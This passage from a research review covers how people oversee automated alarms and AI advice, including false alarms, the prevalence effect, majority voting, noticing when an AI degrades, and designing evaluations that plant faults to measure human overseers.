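| Overall d′ | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses reduced reliance, as expected. Students with the miss-prone aid reported more failures when it was silent, but responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid. False alarms reduced compliance. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the aid that made false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect aid. Their d′ was also well below the 3.03 of students with no aid, so they would have detected failures better without it.

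The evidence that false alarms also reduced reliance comes from the joystick task. Before any failure or alarm had occurred, students whose aid made false alarms tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students were watching the gauge instead of trusting the aid to warn them. But the two groups' decisions during silence were almost the same, at 8% for these students and 7% for those with the perfect aid, so an evaluator who looked only at decisions would have found no loss of reliance.

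Students may also have looked at the gauge for a less troubling reason. This aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so even students who trusted its silence had good reason to look at the gauge to prepare for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues considered this, but pointed out that preparation should have made students respond faster to alarms, and they responded more slowly.

Wiczorek and colleagues used less extreme aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green signal. Changing the share of correct green signals from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance with red ones. But reliance on green signals disappeared when only 75% of red signals were correct, even though 90% of green signals were correct in both conditions compared.

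This supports the view that false alarms also damage trust in an alarm's silence. It is weaker evidence that misses leave compliance unchanged, because each group had only 15 students. The students' individual criteria were also uncertain, because calculating a criterion during silence required cases in which a green signal was wrong, and each block of 100 trials had only about four or five.

In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) gave 72 students a similar task, telling some that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. Students could look at an image again before deciding, for a small penalty. When using the aid that made more false alarms, students who thought they were screening for cancer often rechecked both kinds of signal, while those sorting tissue rechecked much less.

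Students also rechecked "no target" signals more often than "target" signals, even when both were right 80% of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people are reluctant to risk a miss, so any doubt about an aid makes them stop relying on its "no target" signals. This is plausible, but the statistical tests did not show that the kind of signal people rechecked depended on the aid. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that false alarms can reduce reliance, but the reason is still unclear.

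### The 70% threshold

A 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when the aid was correct less than about 70% of the time. The studies they included gave participants the raw information and made them aware that the aid could be wrong.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise with stricter methods for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Across 12 studies, they estimated a threshold of 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%), so an aid that is right half the time might help or harm. They found no dependable relationship between an aid's benefit and its true-positive rate, false-positive rate or predictive value.

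The threshold is also hard to apply because "percent correct" is the same as accuracy, which depends heavily on how many uneventful cases the evaluator counts. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software passed their threshold easily if they counted every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored, and fell short if they counted none. They recommend asking controllers which pairs are close enough to be worth counting.

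The two imperfect aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were correct equally often but had different effects. The aid that gave false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than they were with no aid, while the aid that missed failures did not. It is therefore reasonable to treat the 70% figure as a warning that poor aids can do harm, but it is a poor basis for approving a particular aid.

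### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to respond more slowly or less often to true alarms after experiencing many false ones. The slower responses in Dixon and colleagues' experiment are an example. Earlier experiments provide further evidence. Researchers told people that 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true, and people responded to roughly the same share of them. If 25% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from false ones, someone who responds to 25% of all alarms will miss three quarters of the hazards that the alarm detects. Responding to every alarm would be better if a miss were more than three times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, and ignoring every alarm would be better if a miss were less than three times as bad.

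To show that the effect has occurred, a study has to compare people's responses to true alarms with those of similar people who have experienced fewer false alarms. A low response rate alone is not enough, because people who can check an alarm should reject more alarms when more of them are false. The air traffic controllers in Allendoerfer and colleagues' study left about half of the conflict alerts unanswered, with no loss of separation.

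False alarms can also help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching a display for approaching aircraft. The alert made as many false alarms as misses in one experiment and four times as many in the other. With more false alarms, pilots complied less with the alert but were more accurate, and their tracking improved. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses are harmful.

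This was a mild test of the effect because more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, which made most alerts true in both experiments. With the simpler, two-level alert, the predictive value was 78% in the first experiment and 72% in the second. Pilots who learn that nearly three quarters of alerts are true may behave quite differently from operators who learn that only 1 in 50 is true.

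*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) used lower predictive values. Its 51 volunteers, most of them recruited through computing courses and mailing lists, reviewed 50 alarms about suspicious logins. A typical alarm showed one user logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Participants had to escalate real threats to a senior analyst and dismiss harmless cases, such as people using a private network that disguised their location. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86% were.

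| Average per participant | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms escalated (calculated from the other averages) | about 28% | about 23% |
| Escalations that were justified | 80% | 42% |
| All decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in true alarms escalated was not statistically significant. The share of escalations that were justified fell by almost half. The base rate explains this fall, although Layman and Roden suggest that an intrusion detector with fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate. The second group saw more false alarms but was no more inclined to escalate each one. If its participants had escalated 78% of true alarms and 28% of false ones, as the first group did, only about 31% of their escalations would have been justified.

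The experiment therefore provides little evidence that false alarms impaired judgment, though they did make people slower. It doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect either. The second group saw only seven true alarms, so one more miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points. Participants also received no feedback and finished in less than an hour, whereas a real analyst may learn over months that alarms are usually false. Every case came with an alarm, so the experiment could not measure reliance.

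The cause of the false alarms probably matters as well as their number, because in Lees and Lee's study, only the false alarms that drivers could not explain made them less likely to brake in later emergencies.

### Alarms that point to the wrong place

Some alarms also show where the problem is, and these can correctly flag a case that requires action, but for the wrong reason. Huegli and colleagues examined this in their airport-screening experiment, using software that drew frames around possible explosives. Screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the software was not designed to detect. If the software framed a harmless object in a bag that contained a knife, the alarm was a "miscue".

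Huegli and colleagues tested 112 screeners (the paper's highlights give 115) and analysed results from 99. Each screener saw 32 incorrect alarms. One group saw them all in harmless bags, another saw them all in bags with a gun or knife, and a third saw half in each kind of bag.

Screeners whose alarms included miscues missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives. In the group that saw only miscues, half of the knife images contained a miscue. If the harm was limited to those images, the miscue made screeners about 16 points less likely to find the knife, probably because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the framed object. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear. All three groups detected 90% to 93% of explosives, well above the software's 75%.

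An ordinary eight-cell table would hide this problem by counting a miscue as a true alarm, because a bag with a knife requires action and the alarm sounded. An evaluator needs to record whether the alarm identified the actual hazard, and to keep separate tables for hazards the alarm can and cannot detect.

The experiment shows that the location of incorrect alarms matters even when their number stays the same. It had no group without alarms, so it can't show whether the software made knife detection worse overall. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm for a second search. Screeners could then no longer let a bag through based on their decision about the framed object.

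### Scoring responses to AI advice

Studies of AI advice use a similar scheme. When an AI assesses a skin lesion, the label "malignant" is like an alarm and "benign" is like silence. Researchers often reduce the eight cells to two rates, how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

A single override rate for all the alarm's errors can hide how rarely the person catches the most dangerous ones. In the 100,000-case example, the alarm is wrong 10,000 times, and the person overrules it in 7,860 of those cases, or 79%. But 9,800 of the errors are false alarms, and the person overrules only 20 of the 200 misses, or 10%. If misses matter more than false alarms, an evaluator should report the two override rates separately.

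The choice of denominator can change the results even more. *Beyond AI advice* combines ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising deepfakes, and counts only cases where the person's initial judgment differed from the AI's. In these cases, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time.

The AI was right in 77% of all cases. People initially disagreed with correct advice in 21% of all cases and with incorrect advice in 13%. The paper's model assumes that nobody abandons a judgment that the AI shares. Under that assumption, these figures are enough to estimate how often people followed correct and incorrect advice across all cases. They agreed with correct advice from the start in 56% of all cases and switched to it in another 7%, so they followed about 63/77, or 82%, of it. The same calculation for incorrect advice gives 55%.

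| | Initial disagreements only | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect advice rejected (true-positive rate) | 80% | 45% |
| Correct advice rejected (false-positive rate) | 66% | 18% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Criterion for rejecting advice (*c*) | −0.63 | 0.52 |

The same people look too ready to overrule the AI in one column and too reluctant in the other. The first column is better for testing whether advice changes people's minds, because someone who already agreed with the AI may not have been influenced by it. The second is better for measuring oversight, because an incorrect diagnosis does the same harm whether the AI persuaded the person or they made the same mistake on their own.

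Counting only disagreements also requires knowing what people thought before they saw the advice. Six datasets recorded the same people's judgments with and without advice. For the other four, the researchers had to estimate initial disagreement from a separate group that received no advice. Asking for a judgment first may change how people respond to advice, so the result may not apply to a workplace where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

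*Beyond AI advice* proposes that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person settle any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, though 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person. The improvement came entirely from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the final decision was correct about 12 points less often than when people received its advice.

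## How people behave when action is seldom needed

As cases requiring action become rarer, people miss a larger share of them and make fewer unnecessary interventions. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. An overseer who catches 90% of hazards in a test where half the cases are hazardous may catch a much smaller share at work, where hazards are rare, even if the hazards look the same.

### The prevalence effect

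In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found much the same in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), when people looked for a tool among photographs of toys, clothing, birds and food. The table gives the results for ten people who could not change their answers.

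| Base rate | Tools missed | False-positive rate | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

The last two columns come from applying the usual formulas to the group's average rates. The criterion more than doubles while d′ stays almost constant, so by this measure people became more reluctant to report a tool but no worse at recognising one. The close match in d′ is partly luck, because each false-positive rate is based on only four to seven errors.

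Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Breast cancer screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how often mammography specialists missed the same set of cancers in ordinary clinical work and in a session where half the cases were cancers. The specialists missed 30% in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

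The rarity of each type of hazard matters as well as the overall base rate. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Differences in how visible the items were could explain some of this gap.

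### When a majority vote makes misses more common

Whether an employer can solve the problem by adding reviewers depends on how many people miss the hazard to begin with.

Trueblood and colleagues asked students to classify images of white blood cells as blasts, which are cancerous, or non-blasts. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. In another, 57 students began with 50% blasts and then moved to either 10% or 90%. The researchers announced the proportion before each block but did not tell students whether their answers were right. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that students missed an average of 51.1% of blasts at the 10% base rate.

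They then combined the answers of up to seven students by majority vote. This reduced almost every kind of error, but larger groups had more misses at the 10% base rate and more false positives at the 90% base rate, where individuals were also wrong more than half the time.

The case of three people shows why. If each person spots a hazard with probability *p*, the majority is right when all three spot it or exactly two do:

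probability that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

| Chance that one person spots the hazard | Chance that a majority of three does |
|---|---|
| 70% | 78% |
| 48.9% (students at the 10% base rate) | 48.4% |
| 30% | 22% |

Voting follows the majority, so it helps when *p* is above 50% and hurts when it is below. At 48.9% it hurts only slightly, but most groups will miss a hazard that only 30% of people notice. Epping and colleagues attribute the problem to errors that people share, but the formula assumes independent errors. If everyone missed exactly the same hazards, a group vote would give the same result as one person's judgment.

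A group can avoid this problem by intervening whenever any one of three independent members wants to. If each member spots 48.9% of hazards, the group will catch 87%. But it will also intervene unnecessarily more often than each member would alone. If each member intervenes in 5% of sound cases, the group will do so in 14%.

### Reluctance, short searches and wandering minds

Much evidence suggests that low base rates shift people's criterion and mostly leave d′ unchanged. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate near 50% and one of 30% or less. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations of people's scores (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). Experts and novices did not differ reliably.

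The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some studies that found small shifts were never published. Also, Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions.

People can search less carefully when targets are rare even if d′ stays stable. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people also answered "no target" faster when targets were rarer. They argue that rarity changes both how much evidence people need before calling an item a target and how long they search before giving up. Encouraging an overseer to act on weaker suspicions would help with the first effect but not the second, because someone who stops looking early never sees the evidence.

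Some misses happen because people answer too hastily. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer. At base rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, their miss rates were 8%, 19% and 27% before corrections and 4%, 10% and 10% afterwards. After corrections, the effect of rarity was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule it out. They answered in under 3 seconds on average, whereas radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. An undo button may therefore be more useful to someone approving many requests quickly than to someone who spends longer on each, provided the approved action is reversible.

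Attention can also decline during a long watch. In laboratory studies, people doing slow tasks mainly become more reluctant to respond over time, while those doing fast tasks that burden memory become worse at telling signals from noise. These studies typically use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the person moves on. An evaluator can separate the decline in attention from the prevalence effect by comparing performance at the beginning and end of a session with a constant base rate.

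People's attention may drift because targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the model that best predicted misses included mind wandering but not the base rate.

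Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect. Their regression estimates still showed a direct effect of the base rate on misses. They may still overstate the role of mind wandering, because the low-prevalence group reported more of it after displays that contained a target, but not clearly more after displays without one, which made up 90% of what that group saw. Finding a target may have led people to say that they had been concentrating, in which case some reports of mind wandering were results of missing the target rather than causes of the miss.

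People may behave differently when they monitor a system continuously instead of judging separate cases. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that the frequency of targets had no effect on false positives when people watched and waited for a target. It suggests that people who must answer "yes" or "no" for every case can fall back on the most common answer, which people who watch continuously cannot do.

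### How people learn that hazards are rare

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reversed the usual effect by withholding feedback. They analysed data from 51 people who judged whether coloured dots were blue. After 200 dots, the proportion from the blue half of a purple-to-blue scale fell from 50% to 10% without warning. The same people became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more willing when they were not told. Their sensitivity (d′) was largely unchanged in both conditions.

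Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback shows people that most of their errors are now false positives, so they become less ready to say "blue". Without feedback, people notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate by saying it more readily. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, the reversal disappeared if people had already done the task with feedback, as they seemed to carry their reluctance over.

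Withholding feedback does not reliably prevent people from missing rare events. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case enlarged the criterion shift by about one standard deviation, but the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment received no feedback and still missed rare tools more often than common ones. They knew the base rate because the researchers told them.

Many overseers quickly learn when an interruption was unnecessary, because someone complains or the system turns out to be fine, but they may never hear about a hazard they let through. This lopsided feedback probably makes them more reluctant to intervene than full feedback would.

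### Bias or a reasonable response

Decision theory partly justifies this reluctance, since the best criterion rises as hazards become rarer if the harm from each kind of error stays the same. People usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the best criterion would have been 1.04 higher at a base rate of 2% than at 50%, but the actual criterion was only 0.78 higher.

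These people were still too reluctant to report a tool, because their criterion was already high when half the displays contained one. Under the standard model, someone who wanted only to minimise errors would have missed about 20% of the tools at a base rate of 2%. They missed 31%, even though the researchers had told them that it was imperative not to miss any. People can therefore shift their criterion too little when tools become rare and still miss too many of them.

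The mammography study is a more extreme example. Misses rose from 12% in the test session to 30% in the clinic, which corresponds to a criterion shift of 0.65 if d′ stayed the same. For a specialist with an illustrative d′ of 2.5, the recommended shift between base rates of 50% and 0.35% would be 2.26. Someone who missed 12% of cancers in the test would then miss 86% in the clinic. No hospital would want that, so the rule cannot justify starting from the test criterion. If the clinical criterion reflects the real costs, the specialists should have reported far more cancers in the test than they did.

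*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes a simpler rule, that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false positives. In the 1,000-case example, an overseer following this rule would make about 11 misses and 11 unnecessary interventions, letting through more than half the hazards. The rule makes no sense if a miss is much worse than an unnecessary intervention. It also fits Fleck and Mitroff's results poorly, because their participants made roughly ten times as many misses as false positives at every base rate. However, those participants got no feedback, so they had no way of counting either type of error.

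In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but the base rate influenced them more than the rewards did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect of rarity, so reminding them that a rare hazard is important may not be enough.

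Whether a miss reflects bias depends on how it happened. Ignoring weak evidence of a rare hazard can be sensible if interruptions are harmful. A shorter search can be too, because an overseer finds fewer hazards with each extra second when hazards are rare. Pressing the wrong key or not paying attention is harder to defend. An evaluator also has to ask whose interests the overseer is weighing, since the person who gets the complaints about delays may not be the one harmed by a miss.

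### Showing people more hazards

Epping and colleagues tested a remedy with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images had no answer attached, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, and users received feedback after labelling them. Blasts appeared in 20% of these images for half the users and in 50% for the others. Some users answered yes or no, while others stated a probability.

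When only 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the main stream and had a false-positive rate of 10% to 15%. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false positives, which brought the two error rates much closer. The higher share is useful where misses have serious consequences.

Feedback may not have been the only cause of the change. Adding blasts to the feedback images raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%. Prizes also depended only on the known images, which people could not identify until they had answered, so anyone who wanted to win had good reason to answer as though half the images were blasts.

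In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T in two sets of 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. They added 50 extra displays, which gave feedback, to either the first or the second set at random. The extra displays, whether grouped in one block or scattered through the session, improved detection of the targets in the ordinary displays. False-positive rates stayed below 2.2%. Students also searched longer before answering "no target", averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

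Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback itself. The benefit also depended on how closely the added targets resembled the ones people were looking for. When people looked for both Ts and Os, adding mainly one letter helped them find that letter more than the other. An employer who wants to keep overseers alert to several hazards would probably need to show them examples of each.

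Other remedies have a poor record. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including showing people which parts of an image they have not looked at, filming them as they search and making them wait before answering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes, and that only short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback improved detection. These periods also increased false positives. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports success with misleading feedback, but an employer who told overseers about misses they had not made would soon lose their trust.

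### Correcting stated probabilities

If people state how likely a hazard is, an evaluator can correct their answers afterwards. Epping and colleagues used cases with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, that convert a stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *f*:

ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = α ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + β

A larger α pushes answers away from 50%, and a positive β raises all of them. With α and β both equal to 1, for example, a stated 30% becomes 54%. The researchers first corrected each person's answers, then averaged nine people's answers for each image and corrected the averages. The table shows the results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts, with any answer or average above 50% counted as a blast.

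| Method | Blasts missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individual probabilities, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | below 3% |
| Average of nine corrected probabilities | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same averages, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals made misses more common. Epping and colleagues say that this method can overcorrect when hazards are rare, and can be unstable when each person has answered only a modest number of cases with known answers. The 50% cutoff probably contributed too, since an honest estimate for a rare and ambiguous hazard will often be below 50%.

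The second correction worked because the averages were much too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. Raising those averages above 50% turned many misses into hits. The correction keeps the images in the same order whenever α is positive, so lowering the cutoff on the original averages would have given the same decisions. The group's answers therefore already contained the information needed to find most blasts, but the cutoff was too high. An organisation that collects probabilities can move the cutoff to reflect how much harm misses and false alarms would cause it, without retraining anyone.

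### When an AI's errors stop being rare

A person who oversees an AI also needs to know how often it is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues examined whether the doctors and students in their heart-sound experiment noticed a change in the AI's error rate. The AI became less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal, so the base rate of AI errors rose while the base rate of disease stayed constant.

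The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They randomly assigned half of the 48 participants to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the rest saw its answer first. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned this without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI's accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

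One clue to the reason is that people in the group that answered before the AI became less confident in their first answers across the blocks, although the accuracy of those answers did not change significantly. When a person and an AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The table illustrates this for a doctor who is right 75% of the time when working alone and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

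| Block | AI errors in 10 cases | Expected disagreements in 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 |

This doctor would disagree with the AI three times in the first block even though the AI made only one error. A rise to four or five disagreements could easily be due to chance or a run of difficult cases. Someone who believed the 96% figure would naturally blame themselves.

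The experiment provides only limited evidence about how many doctors would notice a decline. Every participant saw the AI get worse, so the experiment can't show how many would have reported a decline if the AI had stayed the same. The order of the blocks was also fixed, and the mismatched pictures make it unclear what caused the results in the last block. A real AI might deteriorate over months, which would give doctors more cases to learn from but make the change less obvious.

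Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than individual doctors to detect such malfunctions. In the illustration, a hospital that pooled thousands of cases would see disagreements rise from 30% to 45% by the second block, a change far too large to be due to chance. To count these disagreements, the hospital would need doctors to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, even though doing so did not improve their final decisions in this experiment.

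## Planning a test with planted faults

An evaluator who plants faults knows in advance which cases require action, but still has to choose how common to make the faults. A test with a realistic base rate contains too few faults to measure much, while raising the rate makes people intervene more readily than they would at work. The table shows how long one person would need to see 20 faults, at 20 seconds per case.

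| Base rate | Cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 200 | 67 minutes |
| 1% | 2,000 | 11 hours |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 111 hours |

*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognise phishing emails, used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine messages. The paper acknowledges that most people receive far fewer fraudulent emails than genuine ones, but a realistic mix would have required each participant to judge many more emails.

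A base rate of 50% is reasonable for comparing two displays or two training courses, since d′ usually changes little with the base rate, but it is a poor choice for predicting how many faults people will miss at work.

### Ways to keep faults rare

One option is to plant a single fault in a long run. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people took several drives with a partially automated system before it failed once, at the end of the last drive. All but three intervened only after passing a speed limit sign too fast, and two hit an obstacle. The earlier drives gave people time to form realistic expectations, but the study produced only 22 responses to a failure.

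Testing many more people in shorter sessions gives more responses. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, studied why people fail to notice obvious things while concentrating on something else. They tested 25,000 people online, each with one critical trial. In several experiments, they showed only some people an unexpected object during that trial, but asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those shown an object said yes, as did 7% of those shown nothing. These rates give a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.45 for the whole group, even though each person had only one critical trial.

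These figures describe a pooled "super subject", not any real person. A miss rate of 29% could mean that everyone misses such an object 29% of the time, or that 29% of people always miss it. The design therefore suits questions about an interface better than questions about a particular employee.

Evaluators can also plant faults in live work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this in the mammography study reported in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, where specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic and 12% in a test session. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's screening work, using invented names and patient numbers. The planted cases raised the base rate only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file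 a final abnormal report.

The false-positive rate on the normal cases was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session. Combined with the miss rates, this gives a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic, and a d′ of 1.79 and a criterion of −0.28 in the session. By this measure, the radiologists were both more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic and worse at recognising it. The drop in d′ is less certain than it looks, because there were only 50 cases of each kind and the clinic figures pool 14 radiologists who may have had different criteria.

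The two settings differed in other ways besides their base rates. Evans and colleagues argue that a cleaner comparison was impossible because raising the base rate in the clinic even to 10% would have alerted the radiologists, and using a realistic rate in the laboratory would have meant reading thousands of normal mammograms.

Airports routinely plant faults in live work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then gives the screener feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that airports use the hit rate to identify weak screeners. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again. A screener could meet this minimum simply by stopping more bags, so an airport should also track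 how often each screener stops harmless bags.

The remaining option is to test people at two or three fairly high base rates and extrapolate to a lower one. For example, participants in Fleck and Mitroff's tool-search study had a criterion of 0.59 when half the pictures contained a tool and 0.99 when 10% did. If the criterion rises linearly with the logarithm of the odds against a tool, it should be about 1.30 at a base rate of 2%. With d′ unchanged, people would then miss 29% of tools. They actually missed 31%. The prediction is close, but it comes from one small data set, and extrapolating to a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 cases would be much more speculative.

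### How many faults and sound cases to include

A participant's response to the first planted fault is the closest to how they would respond in real work, because people behave differently once they have met one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents on programming tasks with hidden defects, such as faulty refund logic. They resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, although they were equally likely to make extra checks in both. Practice is a plausible reason for the improvement, but other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

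Drivers can also become practised. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that repeating only a few failure types can bias people's responses, and its experiment used a wide range instead.

Planting faults can also improve the performance an evaluator is trying to measure. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, extra displays raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. When the extra displays contained only one of the two letters people were looking for, detection of the other did not improve. A company that always plants the same kind of fault may therefore see its scores rise while its staff get no better at finding other kinds. It could guard against this by varying the faults, holding some types back and reporting each person's result on their first planted fault separately.

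Despite these problems, scoring an individual requires testing them with several faults. To measure how well overseers perform in general, one fault for each of 100 people is more informative than ten faults for each of ten people, because people differ.

The test also needs enough sound cases to measure the false-positive rate. *It’s the deceiver and the receiver* used 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones, all from real sources, and scored errors on both. Twenty sound cases are enough to identify an overseer who rejects half of all cases. But an overseer with a false-positive rate of 5% has a 36% chance of making no unnecessary interventions in 20 sound cases, and the test could not then distinguish them from someone who never makes any. With 200 sound cases, the same overseer would make about ten unnecessary interventions.

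Some sound cases should look suspicious. If every dangerous command in a test deletes something and no harmless one does, a person could get a perfect score by rejecting every deletion. It is better to report results for ordinary and suspicious-looking sound cases separately, since a test with many suspicious ones will exaggerate how often people interrupt normal work.

### What participants know and what they stand to lose

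Telling people that a test is about spotting faults makes them look for faults. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* lists this among its limitations, because its participants knew the aim of the research and also had unlimited time to judge each email. Telling participants nothing may also be unrealistic, since real overseers usually know that the system can fail. It is best to tell participants as much as people in the actual job know.

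If it is unclear how much participants should know about the system's errors, the evaluator can vary what they are told. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with an automated mine detector in which one group knew which kind of error the detector tended to make and another did not. Each person used the detector at two settings with the same sensitivity (d′) and the same accuracy of 83%. It gave false alarms in 12% of mine-free trials at one setting and 24% at the other. Half the trials contained a mine, so the results may not apply where mines are rare.

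Live tests raise a question of consent. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study agreed in advance to take part, but did not know which cases were planted. An employer could ask staff for similar consent well before planting the first fault, so that the request has less effect on how they work during the test.

People may also take less care with a system that isn't theirs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of AI oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw an AI agent on eight others. The tasks used sample websites and fictional personal information, so participants lost nothing if the agent gave that information away. Using people's own work would make the test more realistic, but the evaluator would need to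 be able to stop planted faults from doing damage.

### Making planted faults realistic

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from an airport's threat projection system. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

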